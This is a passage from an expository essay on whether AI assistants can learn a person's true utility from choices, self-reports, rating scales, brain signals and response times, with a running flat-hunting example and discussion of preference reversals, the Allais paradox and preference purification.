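Memory would matter less if the assistant asked Maya what she was picking flats for while she was picking them. But in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes their experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They cited differences between the stockings that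 didn't exist.

The best evidence that people can report their own utility comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices, each between two hypothetical rental homes that varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

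About half the people in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Other participants, who saw all the choices and earned money for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. This suggests that the choosers weren't just inferring their weights from their own behaviour. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes than about their weights. Those who had used a particular shortcut, such as looking at only one attribute, were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't.

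Morris and colleagues think that older experiments underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40 per cent of their own participants did. That criticism doesn't explain the stockings experiment, where people missed the influence of position. The two results are compatible if people can report the considerations they deliberately use but miss influences they wouldn't regard as reasons. For example, Maya may know that she cares more about the commute than the kitchen without realising that she favours whichever flat the assistant lists last.

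Maya also has a harder task than the participants, who had a list of the nine attributes. She has to come up with the attributes herself, and she might forget to mention daylight. Even if she reports her weights perfectly, they describe only her decision utility. She could know exactly how much weight she gives the commute and still be wrong about how unpleasant it will be.

Choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can be wrong about what they chose as well as why. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Wu tried the same thing with 50 people comparing AI-written answers. Four times per person, the page where they had to justify their choice showed the rejected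 answer labelled as the one they had selected. They detected 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name, "morning star", with the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

Some of these people probably noticed more than they admitted. Wu found that 40 per cent of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the swaps afterwards without having objected to any. Some of the written reasons fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. Wu thinks this doesn't matter for AI training, since a company collecting labels gets the wrong label either way. But it matters a good deal when judging whether people know their own preferences, because someone who notices a swap and says nothing may know them quite well.

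The preferences in Wu's study were probably also weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people detected between a third and a half of the swaps. Maya would surely notice if the assistant sent her a lease for flat A instead of B, but she might not notice if it told her she had said daylight mattered more than a quiet street, when she had said the opposite.

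Some answers may not report a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They examined two datasets of the human ratings that companies use to train AI systems. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency is biased in particular directions, so collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't cancel it out.

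### What a rating means

Even if Maya knows exactly how she feels, she has to turn the feeling into an answer on a scale to tell the assistant. Economists regained interest in such answers in the 1970s, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*. A long-running American survey, for example, asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. These answers have an order, but we can't tell from them how far apart they are.

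Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that, because of this, the answers usually can't show which of two groups is happier on average. Two imaginary towns illustrate the problem.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers score 1, 2, 3 | Average if they score 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.50 |
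| Southtown | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.65 |

Northtown ranks as happier if the steps between answers are equal, but Southtown does if the top step is three times as large as the bottom one. Both sets of scores keep the answers in the right order.

Researchers often try to get around this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and estimating the curve from the answers. If we put the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1, Northtown has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.47, while Southtown has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. So Northtown comes out ahead. But we can replace every person's happiness h with exp(ch), where c is any positive number, without changing who is happier than whom. If a town's mean was μ and its standard deviation was σ, its new mean is

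exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

The second term favours the town with more spread, so Southtown overtakes Northtown once c is larger than

2(μ_N − μ_S) / (σ_S² − σ_N²) ≈ 0.17.

This requires very little skew. At that value of c, average happiness in each town is no higher than about the 53rd percentile, while average American income is at the 74th, according to Bond and Lang's 2018 appendix. A different transformation, which stretches the bottom of the scale instead of the top, can reverse rankings in which the happier group has more spread. One of the two transformations can therefore reverse the ranking unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal, which no sample can prove.

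The conditions are even stricter if we don't assume a shape for the distribution. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can give the lowest one and nobody in the other group can give the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. Bond and Lang looked at nine well-known findings about happiness, and the data for none of them met these conditions.

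One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average happiness in the United States hasn't risen as the country has grown richer. Bond and Lang found that American happiness becomes less spread out as income rises, so the paradox can disappear if differences among unhappy people are larger than the bell curve implies. A moderate stretch of the bottom of the scale (c = 0.68) removes the negative relation between income and happiness, but a positive relation that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level requires a much larger stretch (c = 2.25). Both stretches are consistent with the data, so a researcher has to decide how much stretching is believable.

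Kaiser and Vendrik replied that, for almost all the variables researchers care about, reversing the result is either impossible or requires an implausible scale. Bond and Lang are right that the ordered answers alone don't determine the ranking, but we usually know something else about how people use scales. If the top step would have to be fifty times the size of the others to reverse a finding, most people would keep the finding. The reply is weaker for close calls like Northtown and Southtown.

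In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), Anthony Lepinteur and a colleague re-examined results from more than 80 papers in leading economics journals to see which would hold if the steps were only a little unequal. Mildly unequal steps rarely changed whether something appeared to make people more or less satisfied, but they made estimates of the relative size of effects unreliable. Maya's assistant can already assume that she would like a shorter commute and a lower rent. To choose between flats, it needs the relative size of those effects to estimate how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to her. If a shorter commute would raise her satisfaction from 5 to 6 and a lower rent would raise it from 8 to 9, the two are worth the same to her only if those two steps are equal.

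People may also use the same scale differently from one another. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to correct for this with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. *Layer 1*, an online outline of the paper, describes the correction as a "shifter", for where a person centres the scale, and a "stretcher", for how widely the person spreads answers over it. In its simplest form,

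answer = shift + stretch × feeling.

Suppose Maya and her colleague both rate how dark two grey squares are. Maya answers 4 and 8, and the colleague answers 5 and 7. If we take Maya's scale as the standard, the colleague has a stretch of 0.5 and a shift of 3. When Maya rates her flat 8 and the colleague rates another flat 7, the colleague's corrected rating is (7 − 3)/0.5 = 8, the same as Maya's.

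Benjamin and colleagues found that about 3,350 online workers differed substantially in how they used scales, and that the differences were related to demographic characteristics. A larger survey therefore wouldn't remove the problem from comparisons between groups. In a 2025 evaluation of the paper, Kaiser called the method a major innovation but wanted it tested on more diverse and reliable samples. The correction also works only if people use the scale the same way for their feelings as for the calibration questions. If the colleague avoids the ends of the scale when judging greys but uses all of it when judging flats, the 7 was already right and the correction has made it worse.

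## Can brain activity or response times reveal it?

If the assistant could measure Maya's reaction to a flat directly, it wouldn't have to worry about how she uses a rating scale. Researchers have looked for such a measure in brain activity and in the time people take to choose, both of which people produce without being asked. Neither has replaced choices and reports, because researchers still need choices, or somebody's labels, to interpret the signals. But response times can add information about how strong a preference is, which choices alone leave out.

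### A common currency in the brain

To choose between flats B and C, Maya has to weigh 150 a month against 15 minutes of commuting. One theory is that her brain converts money, time and everything else she cares about into a single quantity, and she picks the option with the most of it. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that neuroeconomists, who combine economics with brain research, think of subjective value as a "common neural currency" of this kind.

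*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) is a recent defence of the theory. Sripada holds that the brain has a common currency only if it represents how much better one option is than another, as well as how the options rank. If an assistant could read that quantity, it could put Maya's flats on an interval scale without offering her any lotteries. It would be measuring decision utility, though, because Sripada defines value by its role in choice and sets aside its links with pleasure and pain.

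Much of the evidence comes from brain scans of people looking at things they might want. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead) and the ventral striatum (deeper in the brain) rises with the expected value of what is on offer. This happens with food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods and social gains, and the activity predicts which of them people choose. Sripada also argues that a common scale requires storing and revising far fewer values than the alternatives. Someone comparing 20 goods in pairs would have to store 190 trade-offs and revise 19 of them whenever one good became less useful. With a single scale, they would store 20 values and revise only one.

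In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) tested whether the brain uses the same scale for sights and sounds. Twenty people repeatedly chose between two colours, two tones, or a colour and a tone, while the chances of a reward kept changing. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the options whether people saw or heard them. Parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracked value separately for each sense. These separate signals disappeared when people followed instructions about which option to pick, so they weren't just responses to colours and tones.

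### What else the signal could be

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain may not compute values at all in many choices, because the signals only correlate with value. When Maya sees a flat she likes, she also pays more attention to it and gets ready to click on it, and either could produce the same activity. Experimenters can control for some of these explanations, but not for attention that she doesn't show.

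Researchers can't look for brain activity that tracks value until they have an estimate of value, and they get that estimate from choices. Dang and colleagues, for example, fitted a model to each person's choices and rewards. The model predicted 74 per cent of choices correctly, and they then searched the scans for activity that followed its values. If a scan suggested that Maya valued C more than B, but she kept picking B, researchers would have no independent way to tell whether the scan or the choice was wrong. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

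Despite this circularity, an assistant could calibrate a scanner on some of Maya's choices and use it to predict others, including choices among flats she has only looked at. But the assistant would still judge the scanner by how well it predicted her choices, so it couldn't use the scanner to find out when those choices were mistaken.

Some of the signals also depend on what else is available. Hayden and Niv describe neurons that respond weakly to an option when it appears with a better one and strongly when it appears with a worse one. When two options appear one after the other, responses to the second reflect the difference between them. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers use "subjective value" for the worth of an outcome, the worth of an uncertain option, and the difference between two options. A signal of the difference between flats B and C wouldn't give the assistant a score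 for either one to compare with the next listing.

People can also choose sensibly without computing an overall value. Hayden and Niv give the example of someone hunting for a flat who compares the options on one attribute and picks the best on that attribute. About half the participants in the rental-home experiments by Morris and colleagues seem to have done this, so their brains might not have held an overall value for each home that a researcher could find.

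Some reinforcement learning algorithms also choose without values. They learn a policy directly, by making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such an algorithm may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. That choice is optimal, but nobody could tell from the weights that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

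Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people seem to have learned this way. Participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second, they tended to pick the less punishing one. That makes little sense if they were comparing values, but we would expect it if they had learned to favour one option in each pair.

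Sripada replies that learning a policy still requires a currency. To decide whether to make an action more or less likely, the algorithm uses the total reward that followed, and if some of the reward was food and some was safety, it has to add them up on one scale. The person needs the currency to learn but may not need it to choose. Sripada partly agrees with the critics about shortcuts, because someone using one doesn't choose directly by the value of the options. But people seem to learn which shortcuts are worth using in which situations, and Sripada thinks they compare the shortcuts by value.

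Another objection is that irrelevant alternatives change people's preferences. Suppose employers are evenly split between a candidate with a good personality and one with a strong work ethic. If a second candidate with a good personality applies, the first one loses many supporters, while the hard worker keeps theirs. No fixed utility function fits this pattern. Sripada answers that economists use a utility function to summarise consistent preferences, whereas value in the brain is part of a mechanism that can produce inconsistent choices. If an employer's attention wanders between personality and work ethic, the two similar candidates both appeal most when the employer is thinking about personality, so each is chosen only some of those times.

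These replies may keep the theory viable, but they make the currency much harder to use as a measure of utility. If Maya's brain uses value only while she learns, scanning her as she chooses a flat could miss it. If she uses value to pick a shortcut, the scan might show how useful the shortcut is instead of how good the flat is. And if her values depend on where her attention is, two scans of her looking at the same flat could give different results.

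The two sides would also accept different evidence as decisive. Hayden and Niv want to know whether neurons respond the same way to a new combination of two cues, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, as to a single cue promising 0.2 ml. They also want evidence that the response stays the same when an experimenter makes someone prefer an option without changing what it is worth, for instance by showing it repeatedly. They knew of nobody who had done the first test, and they report that activity in these regions does change in studies like the second. Sripada would give up the theory for a particular kind of choice if strong evidence showed that people made such choices using only fixed rules or rankings, and would give it up altogether if most of the proposed mechanisms failed. Sripada accepts that the evidence for these mechanisms is still contested.

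### Training machines on brain signals

Engineers can try to use brain signals without settling this argument. Several have used the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, including one made by a robot, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. A neural network estimated the probability p that a person had seen an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p on top of its ordinary rewards and penalties. Arms trained this way did about as well as arms trained with a detailed reward designed by hand, often even when the network detected a person's error signals only slightly better than chance.

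Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counted:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p).

The arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the brain signal, 37 per cent with α at 0.3, and 14 per cent with α at 0.5. It had the fewest collisions on average at 0.5, the highest setting, so it may have become too cautious to finish the task. The results varied by around 40 percentage points either way, so the improvement from 22 to 37 per cent is encouraging but uncertain.

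Both experiments replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a different, real robot. Those people weren't reacting to the simulated arm, so it couldn't have learned what they thought of its movements. The experiments show that a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, but they don't show that it can learn what a particular person wants.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the video game Flappy Bird, then used a decoder to estimate from the recordings how well the robot or game character was performing. The table shows the range of the decoder's F1 scores across the tasks. F1 combines how many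 cases of each kind the decoder finds with how often it is right when it assigns a case to that kind.

| Whose recordings | Two levels of performance (chance: 0.50) | Three levels (chance: 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| New people | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.51 |

The decoder barely worked on new people until the researchers calibrated it with some of each person's data, and even then it could tell good performance from bad only slightly better than chance. Many EEG systems have also needed calibration for each user, according to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025).

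A follow-up by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the decoded signal to the arm's reward made almost no difference. The arm learned faster when the signal was instead used to adjust its estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. This benefit shrank when the researchers added errors to the decoder's output, which suggests that the brain recordings contributed to the faster learning.

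A nearly optimal policy supplied the labels for training the decoder, so the decoder used brain signals to guess whether the robot had acted well by that policy's standards. The researchers assumed that the people watching would agree with the policy. Someone who wanted the arm to move slowly around a glass vase might disagree, and a decoder trained on these labels would learn to treat that person's approval as a sign of bad performance. An assistant for Maya would have the same difficulty, because somebody would have to know which flats she thought were good before they could train a decoder to recognise her brain's reaction to a good flat.

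### Why strong preferences are fast

Response times are much easier to collect, since any website can record how long Maya takes to pick a flat. Psychologists often explain them with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence.

Suppose Maya is comparing B with C. She first spends some time reading the listings, which psychologists call non-decision time. She then weighs up the flats, starting from a total of zero. Evidence for B pushes the total up and evidence for C pushes it down. The total changes by v per second on average, where v, the drift, is the difference in utility between the flats, but it also moves up and down at random. After t seconds of weighing up, it is

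E(t) = vt + B(t),

where B(t) is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of t. Maya chooses B as soon as the total reaches a barrier at a, and C if it reaches −a first.

If she strongly prefers B, the drift is large, and the total soon reaches the upper barrier. If she hardly cares, the total wanders for longer and may end up at either barrier. This would explain why people can spend so long choosing a tin of tuna, an example Hayden and Niv use to show how badly people trade time against money. A higher barrier means that Maya is more cautious, so she takes longer and chooses more consistently. The probability that she picks B is

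P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2av)],

which is the noisy-choice model with the amount of noise, σ, equal to 1/(2a).

The model also connects her choices with her speed. Code each choice as +1 for B and −1 for C. Because the total always finishes at a or −a, its average value at the end is a times her mean choice. But the total also grows by v per second on average, and the noise averages out to zero, so the same value must equal v times her mean decision time. Therefore

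a × mean choice = v × mean decision time,

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a.

Response times help most when choices alone are no longer informative. Suppose Maya always picks B over a damp basement and over a flat beside a motorway. Her mean choice is 1 in both cases, so counting choices can't show which flat she dislikes more. If she takes two seconds on average to reject the basement and one second to reject the motorway flat, v/a is 0.5 for the basement and 1 for the motorway flat. The utility gap between B and the motorway flat is therefore twice the gap between B and the basement.

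Maya picks B over C 73 per cent of the time, and her colleague does so 95 per cent of the time. Response times can also help to show whether the colleague cares more about the difference or just chooses more consistently. Suppose Maya takes four seconds on average. If the colleague cares three times as much and is equally cautious, the model predicts an average of about 2.6 seconds. If the colleague cares exactly as much as Maya but is three times as cautious, it predicts about 23 seconds. The assistant could easily tell these cases apart by timing the choices, provided that the evidence is equally noisy for both people.

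Response times, like consistency, partly reflect how easy two options are to compare, so they don't solve the problem of the flat that is identical to B but costs 5 a month less. Maya would probably pick the cheaper flat almost instantly, so the model would put it far above B, just as counting her choices did.

### Learning from speed in practice

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned the ratio into a practical method. For each pair of options, the method divides the average choice by the average decision time, then uses linear regression to relate the results to differences in the options' features. For Maya, the regression would estimate how much each unit of rent and each minute of commuting counts. In tests on three real datasets of choices and response times, the method identified a person's best option more reliably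 than one that used choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and then simulated new answers with it. The benefit could be smaller if real people don't follow the model.

The method also needs several answers to the same question to calculate the averages, while the data used to train AI systems often contain only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by predicting the average decision time for each pair. With the barrier set at 1, the difference in reward, r, times the average time should equal the average choice. An obvious approach is to choose r to minimise the average of

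(Y − r·t)²,

where Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and t is the predicted time. But any error in t then produces an error in r. They instead minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²,

where T is the time the person actually took and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, which can come from choices alone. If t is too high by some amount d, the last term is too large by r·d, but the middle term is too small by r₀·d. The two errors nearly cancel as long as r₀ is close to r.

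Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when reward depends linearly on the features, the error of estimates based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, whereas the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in an experiment with about 500,000 AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times, so the experiment didn't test how the method handles distractions such as phone calls.

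Reading time is a particular problem with text. Suppose Maya needs one second to read each listing before deciding. The recorded times for the basement and the motorway flat are then three and two seconds, and an assistant that didn't subtract the reading time would estimate that the second gap was only 1.5 times the first. If the motorway listing took an extra second to read because its description was long, the two gaps would look equal. Li and colleagues found that ignoring reading time made little difference in their simulations, but they assumed reading time was the same for every question. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that it may vary with the text.

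*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) makes a much weaker assumption, that the same person answers faster when their preference is stronger. The method ranks each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains a reward model to predict larger differences in utility for the faster ones. It never compares response times between people, who may read at different speeds. In principle, the order of the times can be enough to recover utilities on an interval scale, because the order of enough utility differences determines their relative sizes.

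On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a standard model trained on choices alone while using 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. It got nothing useful from the real response times in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI-written answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because participants also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, so the recorded times included much more than the decision.

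The method worked better when it used agreement among the four people who judged each pair instead of response speed. This raised the reward model's score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 3 percentage points. But agreement among people doesn't measure how strong each person's preference is. If four renters all slightly prefer B to C, they agree completely, and the method would treat their weak preference as a strong one.

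## Is there a stable utility to be found?

An assistant can learn about Maya's utility from her choices, reports, brain scans and response times only if she has a fairly definite utility. Experiments since the 1970s give some reason to doubt that people do, because many people rank the same options differently depending on how an experimenter asks. What people want can also change over time, sometimes because of the system meant to learn it.

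### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people rank bets the same way when they choose between them as when they price them. They asked 173 students to choose from pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet and a risky bet with roughly the same average payoff, such as these two:

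| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Risky | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If one utility function lay behind all of a student's answers, the student would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Across six pairs, the answers actually divided like this:

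| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the risky bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the risky one 83 per cent of the time, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. When they chose the risky bet, they put a higher price on the safe one only 6 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this pattern preference reversal.

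Random slips can't explain it. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer when choosing or pricing, with a separate error rate for each task. If a and b are the numbers in the top row of the table, and c and d are those in the bottom row, this model implies that

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

The right side comes to 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25 for any probability p. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. On a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the safe bet, they averaged 3.10 when they went on to price the risky one higher and 3.06 when they didn't.

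Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. The students' asking prices were $3.56 above the average payoff for risky bets, but 7 cents below it for safe ones. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the winnings affected only prices, and the relative size of the losses affected only choices.

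Reversals also happened when 14 students played the bets for real winnings and made each decision three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of them about their reversals. One had consistently chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, but his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. A trader could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bets and 150 fewer points, and the trader could start again. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

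Some economists suspected that careless experiments caused the preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. But the reversals persisted despite all their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) note. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals.

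### The Allais paradox and a coffee mug

Preference reversals involve two different tasks, but people can also be inconsistent when they only make choices. The best-known example is a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

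| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference means that

u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000) + 0.01 × u(0).

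Subtracting 0.89 × u(500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.01 × u(0).

The second preference means that

0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(500,000) + 0.89 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives exactly the opposite of the first result. So no utility function fits both preferences, however much or little the person likes risk.

These preferences violate independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing the same thing into two lotteries. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the other tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

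Savage himself first chose gambles 1 and 4. After setting out the tickets as in the table, he decided that he really preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4, and felt he had corrected an error. But someone else might look at the same table and still think a guaranteed fortune is special, because gamble 2 carries a small chance of winning nothing after turning down $500,000.

It is harder to justify how people value coffee mugs. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) in which some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Others were given a mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same amounts. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, so only the description of the choice differed. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The usual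 explanation is that people see selling the mug as a loss, and losses affect them more than equal gains. Hardly anyone would say that the wording is a good reason to more than double the price, but we still can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### What lies behind the answers

Economists can keep the idea of a true utility by treating inconsistent answers as mistakes about it. Some answers clearly are mistakes. Infante and colleagues mention customers who fail to pick the cheapest of several energy suppliers that all sell the same product. We can call this a mistake because we know the customers would rather pay less. Savage and the students who changed their answers after a little persuasion also seem to have thought they had made mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test rules out purely random error, but it doesn't rule out a true utility that people report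 with a consistent bias, such as asking too much for risky bets. But it is hard to know which answers are biased. Treating choices as the truth and prices as the mistake would resolve the inconsistency over the bets, but not the Allais paradox, where both answers are choices.

Slovic and others argue instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. This fits the finding that people focus more on prizes when pricing bets and more on losses when choosing between them, since the two tasks seem to involve different calculations. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he used "two different models" and wouldn't change either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites further evidence that choosing affects later preferences. After people choose between two options, they often value the one they picked more and the other one less, mostly when their original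 preference was weak or uncertain. But construction has limits, since no wording would make many people prefer $3 to $4. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the average payoffs of their bets, so it is unsurprising that small differences in method could change the ranking.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed a third view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and good incentives to discover them. The best evidence for this comes from markets. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round, but repetition and feedback made them less common. Experience might reveal an existing preference, but bidders who see what other people pay may also just move towards the market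 price. The casino gamblers still made reversals, although they had presumably had plenty of practice.

All three views are probably right about some preferences. Maya's preference for a lower rent, other things being equal, is about as stable as a preference can be. But she may work out her exact trade-off between rent and commuting only when the assistant asks. Her answer might then depend on whether it asks how much more rent she would pay for a commute 15 minutes shorter, or how much lower the rent would have to be for her to accept one 15 minutes longer. Plott's view offers her little help, since few people rent enough flats to discover their preferences by repetition.

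### Correcting people's mistakes

Many economists think they can deal with these inconsistencies by working out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better decisions, define a mistake as a decision someone would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This resembles Harsanyi's proposal to define utility by informed preferences. The approach works well for Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine, because his wish to get better determines which medicine he would choose if he knew the facts.

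Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) proposed a quantitative method for purification. They start from prospect theory, in which people give an outcome with probability p a decision weight w(p) that may differ from p, and give extra weight to losses. Decision weights can explain the Allais paradox if raising a chance from 99 per cent to certainty adds much more weight than raising it from 10 to 11 per cent. The method estimates the weights from a person's choices, then replaces them with the actual probabilities and removes the extra weight on losses.

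Maya's own answers show what this correction would do. With A at 0 and B at 1, the assistant put C at 0.7, because she found it as good as a 0.7 chance of B. Suppose the assistant now discovers that a 0.7 chance has a weight of only 0.5 in her decisions. The corrected utility of C is

u(C) = w(0.7) × 1 = 0.5.

The assistant would then turn down C for a 0.6 chance of B, although Maya would prefer C. If she had misjudged the odds, this would help her. But if she gives the gamble less weight because she hates not knowing where she will live, the correction removes something she cares about.

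Infante and colleagues make a similar objection. People who face the Allais problem know the probabilities and could repeat them if asked, because the experimenter has just told them. They behave as if they had the probabilities wrong, but that doesn't mean they reasoned with the wrong ones. Expected utility theory roughly predicts people's choices between such gambles, but Infante and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat it as a rough description of how people think.

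They argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has explained what mental process would give this agent its preferences. To show why perfect reasoning isn't enough to produce them, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect knowledge, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is. Those facts may still not settle which matters more to him, and if they don't, he makes no reasoning error by taking whatever is at the front. In that case, the cafeteria's manager can't find Joe's true preference by asking what he would choose if he made no mistakes.

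Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can look for the consistent preferences that best fit Joe's attitudes without claiming that some part of Joe already has them.

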